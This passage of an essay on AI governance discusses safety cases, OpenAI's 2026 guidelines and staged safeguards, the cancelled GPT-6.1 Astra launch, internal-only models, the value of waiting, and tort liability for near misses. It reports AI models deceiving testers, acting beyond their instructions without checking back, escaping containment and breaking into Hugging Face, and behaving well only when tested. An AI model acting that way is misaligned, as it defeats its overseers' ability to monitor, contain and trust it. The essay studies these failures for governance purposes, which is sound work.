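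Small models may also lack the abilities that would make a fault dangerous. Researchers could plant faults in more capable models instead, but the experiment would then carry more of the risk it is meant to measure. For example, nobody could safely test a takeover by giving a misaligned model a real chance to carry one out.

### Safety cases

Someone has to decide whether the evidence from thresholds and experiments justifies proceeding. In a safety case, the developer explains why it does, so that others can challenge the reasoning. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, take the method from industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers should be able to explain, before they develop or deploy a system, why they think it is safe enough. For example, a developer might argue that a model could not break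 out of its test environment, or that monitors would catch it in time if it did.

This puts the burden of proof on the developer, so missing evidence counts against going ahead. Morone and Woodhouse found that American regulation had moved in this direction over several decades, but that the principle was hard to apply when officials had thousands of chemicals to examine and too few staff.

OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases on September 28, 2026, while its most capable models were still paused after the second escape. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors would be hard, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

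卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* summarises OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. A safety case has to cover how the company trains the model to behave well, contains it, and monitors it. Developers should find and repair exercises that a model can pass by cheating, and keep tamper-proof records of the model's actions. If an urgent alert goes unanswered for too long, the training run should pause automatically. The company should also have a plan for pausing every run that depends on a safety case if someone discovers a flaw that undermines that case, such as a new security hole.

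The guidelines also give people inside OpenAI a reason to look for mistakes. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report on each safety case, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. After a serious incident, researchers should trace its cause by experiment, and the company should publish the findings. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

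A safety case can make people more confident without making anything safer. In September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In 2009, an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had underrated the hazard that destroyed the aircraft. They had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm it.

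Even a careful safety case may contain a mistake, and that possibility can matter more than the calculated risk. Suppose a developer estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the reasoning is wrong, in which case the true chance is one in 100. The overall chance is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the original estimate. To justify a claim of one in a million, the developer would have to be almost certain of every important step in the reasoning, which is implausible for a technology whose makers expect it to surprise them.

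A dissenting report makes mistakes easier to find, but only if staff feel free to write a harsh one. According to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report carried in The Straits Times, two employees told executives months before the July intrusion that the company's test security was inadequate. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to meet release dates. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

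OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They argued that the freedom to disagree openly and consult outside experts is itself a safety mechanism. They are parties to the dispute, so their letter is not neutral evidence about why OpenAI dismissed them. But when a company relies on employees to find flaws in its safety arguments, they are less likely to report those flaws if they expect to be punished for it.

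On November 18, OpenAI set out how its safeguards should change as a model moves from research to public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on keeping the model in a closed environment. When staff start to use the model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely. When customers get access, OpenAI adds protection against large-scale misuse. The model must pass a review before each move. If monitoring shows that a model in training has reached the internet, the system now stops the work automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

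This resembles the early rules for genetic engineering, which started with strict containment and loosened as evidence accumulated. But relaxing the rules for some bacteria does not make others more likely to escape, whereas each new AI model may be better at escaping than the last. Developers may therefore have to return to strict containment for every new model, however well the previous one behaved.

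### The launch OpenAI called off

Testing before release caught a serious fault in September 2026. OpenAI had planned to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. On September 28 the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that it was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

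This is good evidence for OpenAI's claim that it can find failures early and hold models back, even at a commercial cost. But the public can't tell how close the model came to passing, or how much harm it might have done. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, approved of the decision and compared it to a carmaker holding back a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also said OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to hurt anyone. His research suggests that testing one agent can't always predict what a group will do.

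In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed might not remove the underlying cause. Barez wanted evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests, and independent oversight of the decision. This soon became a practical question, because OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November.

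The tests also caught Astra only because it misbehaved where testers could see it. Even simple programs can end up behaving well only when tested. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, cites an experiment in which the researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted those that copied themselves faster than their parents. Copying sped up anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying there. They had no plan to deceive him, but his deletions spared fast mutants that didn't show their speed in the test.

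### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

Cancelling a launch doesn't end the danger if the company keeps using the model internally. Axios reported on November 24, 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and internal tests had shown that they were hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

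If a company keeps a model internal, terrorists can't ask it for help unless they steal it, and the company can still delete every copy. This removes most of the danger if the main danger is misuse by customers. But Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

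Anthropic's reply is right about loss of control. Korzekwa argued three years earlier that the usual approach to product safety fails for advanced AI because it assumes that danger begins at release. A faulty brake line can't hurt the public until the car is on the road, but an AI system might escape, or persuade someone to let it out, while its developers are still testing it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on models OpenAI had not released.

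Internal use may also attract less outside scrutiny. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, covers models released to outsiders. It covers internal models only in some cases, and only for risks that come from getting around oversight, though OpenAI says its other internal policies go further than the law requires. A developer that keeps a model internal still bears much of the risk but loses much of what it could have learned from release, since thousands of outside users will find problems that a few hundred employees miss.

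### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why it can be sensible to postpone a choice that looks worthwhile. Their example was building on land that nobody could restore afterwards. If people will soon know more about what the land is worth, leaving it alone has a value of its own, because they can still choose to build later.

The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of being safe, in which case publication brings a benefit of 10 in each of the next two years. It has a 20% chance of being dangerous, in which case publication causes a loss of 50. If the developer waits a year, it will learn whether the model is safe.

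| Choice | If the model is safe (80%) | If it is dangerous (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 20 | −50 | 6 |
| Wait a year, then publish only if it is safe | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Publishing now is better than never publishing, so a developer who considered only those two options would publish. Waiting is better still. It gives up a year's benefit if the model is safe, an average of 8 (0.8 × 10), but avoids an average loss of 10 (0.2 × 50).

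Waiting the year is better than publishing at once only if the developer's tests would catch more than 80% of dangerous models. If they would catch only 60%, waiting is worth 4, which is less than publishing at once. If the loss were a catastrophic 1,000 instead of 50, publishing now would be a very bad bet, and even after a year the developer should publish only if its tests caught more than 96% of dangerous models. A schemer that passes every test would make the year of testing worthless, though the developer could still decide not to publish.

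Research doesn't always produce the needed information in time. Morone and Woodhouse write that investigations of global warming from 1979 through 1985 "probably tripled all previous research". Yet scientists barely narrowed their estimate of the eventual warming, which ranged from 1.5°C to 4.5°C. A pause in AI development is therefore most valuable if researchers decide beforehand what they need to find out and have some prospect of finding it.

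Delay can also do irreversible harm. If a model would help doctors find a treatment, patients who die before its release can't benefit from it, much as Wildavsky argued about banned medicines. In the example, raising the annual benefit from 10 to 15 makes publishing now worth 14 and waiting worth 12. Arrow and Fisher's argument requires people comparing the options to count both the value of what they might learn and the permanent harm from delay, so it doesn't always favor caution.

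Waiting to act may remove the option of acting later. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a tension between knowing enough about a technology to choose the right response and still having the legal and political power to carry it out. People can change course easily early on, when they don't yet know which response is right. By the time they know more, companies, customers and governments may depend on the technology. Morone and Woodhouse make a similar point about global warming, where waiting for better evidence meant continuing to burn fossil fuels. People could describe either a pause in AI releases or a pause in AI regulation as waiting for more information, but a pause in releases keeps more options open.

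Delaying a dangerous model for a year prevents very little if a rival will publish an equally dangerous one next month. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on a series of thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The company argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. It wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but has not said where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass.

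### Charging developers for near misses

A company might take more care if it had to pay for the risks it runs, but ordinary lawsuits can't make it pay in full for the worst harms. If an AI system killed a million people, its developer would go bankrupt long before it had compensated their families, and if nobody survived, there would be no court. A company that considers only its own money can therefore treat a million deaths as no worse than anything else that would bankrupt it.

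In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making AI developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, its developer would compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages (payments beyond compensation) that reflect the catastrophe that might have happened. LawAI, a legal research group, published a version of the argument in which either courts or legislatures could make this change.

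In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil imagines an AI system that harms people while pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Because the problem shows up early, the developer can reprogram the system or shut it down. Weil points out that a system with a better understanding of its situation might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control. The developer took that risk when it deployed the system, and was lucky that the harm was small. Ordinary damages would make the developer pay only for that harm.

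The payment can be calculated in principle. Suppose releasing a certain system carries a one in a million chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected cost is $10 million. If one such release in 100 leads to a near miss that reaches court, and the court charges $1 billion each time, developers would pay an average of $10 million per release, which matches the expected cost. But if only one release in 10,000 leads to a near miss, the charge would have to be $100 billion, which few companies could pay. The penalty was meant to solve the problem of developers being unable to pay for the harm they risk, but the same problem returns when near misses are rare.

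To set the penalty, a court would need good evidence about how likely the catastrophe was when the developer released the system, how much damage it would have done, and how often such systems cause near misses that anyone notices. It would also need to know how closely the small harm is connected to the large one, which Weil wants the formula to weight heavily. If a measure that halves the small harm would also halve the chance of catastrophe, punishing the small harm gives developers a strong reason to prevent both. If the same measure would reduce the chance of catastrophe by only 1%, the penalty mainly encourages developers to prevent the small harm.

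Nuclear regulators can estimate some of these quantities from decades of data on equipment failures. A court assessing an AI system would have to rely on experts whose estimates of catastrophic risk may differ by a factor of a thousand, and damages based on those estimates would differ just as much. Experiments with planted faults could help by showing whether a measure that prevents small failures also prevents larger ones of the same kind.

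The main objection is that companies would have a strong incentive to eliminate the warnings instead of the danger. A developer could train its model out of the embarrassing small failures that lead to lawsuits without fixing what could cause a catastrophe. Weil accepts this in the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, so he wants the size of the penalty to depend on the connection between the small harm and the catastrophe. He also concedes, in a post for LawAI, that liability works badly for catastrophes that are unlikely to be preceded by near misses, since the developer would expect no penalties however great the risk.

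Weil's wider plan would partly make up for this by charging developers before anything goes wrong. As the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes it, developers would be liable for harm even if they had not been careless, and would have to buy more insurance as their models gained dangerous abilities. An insurer has to set a price before the first accident, so it would have a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards. But the insurer would still need the same missing evidence to set that price, and it would have no reason to charge for losses beyond the amount it agreed to cover.
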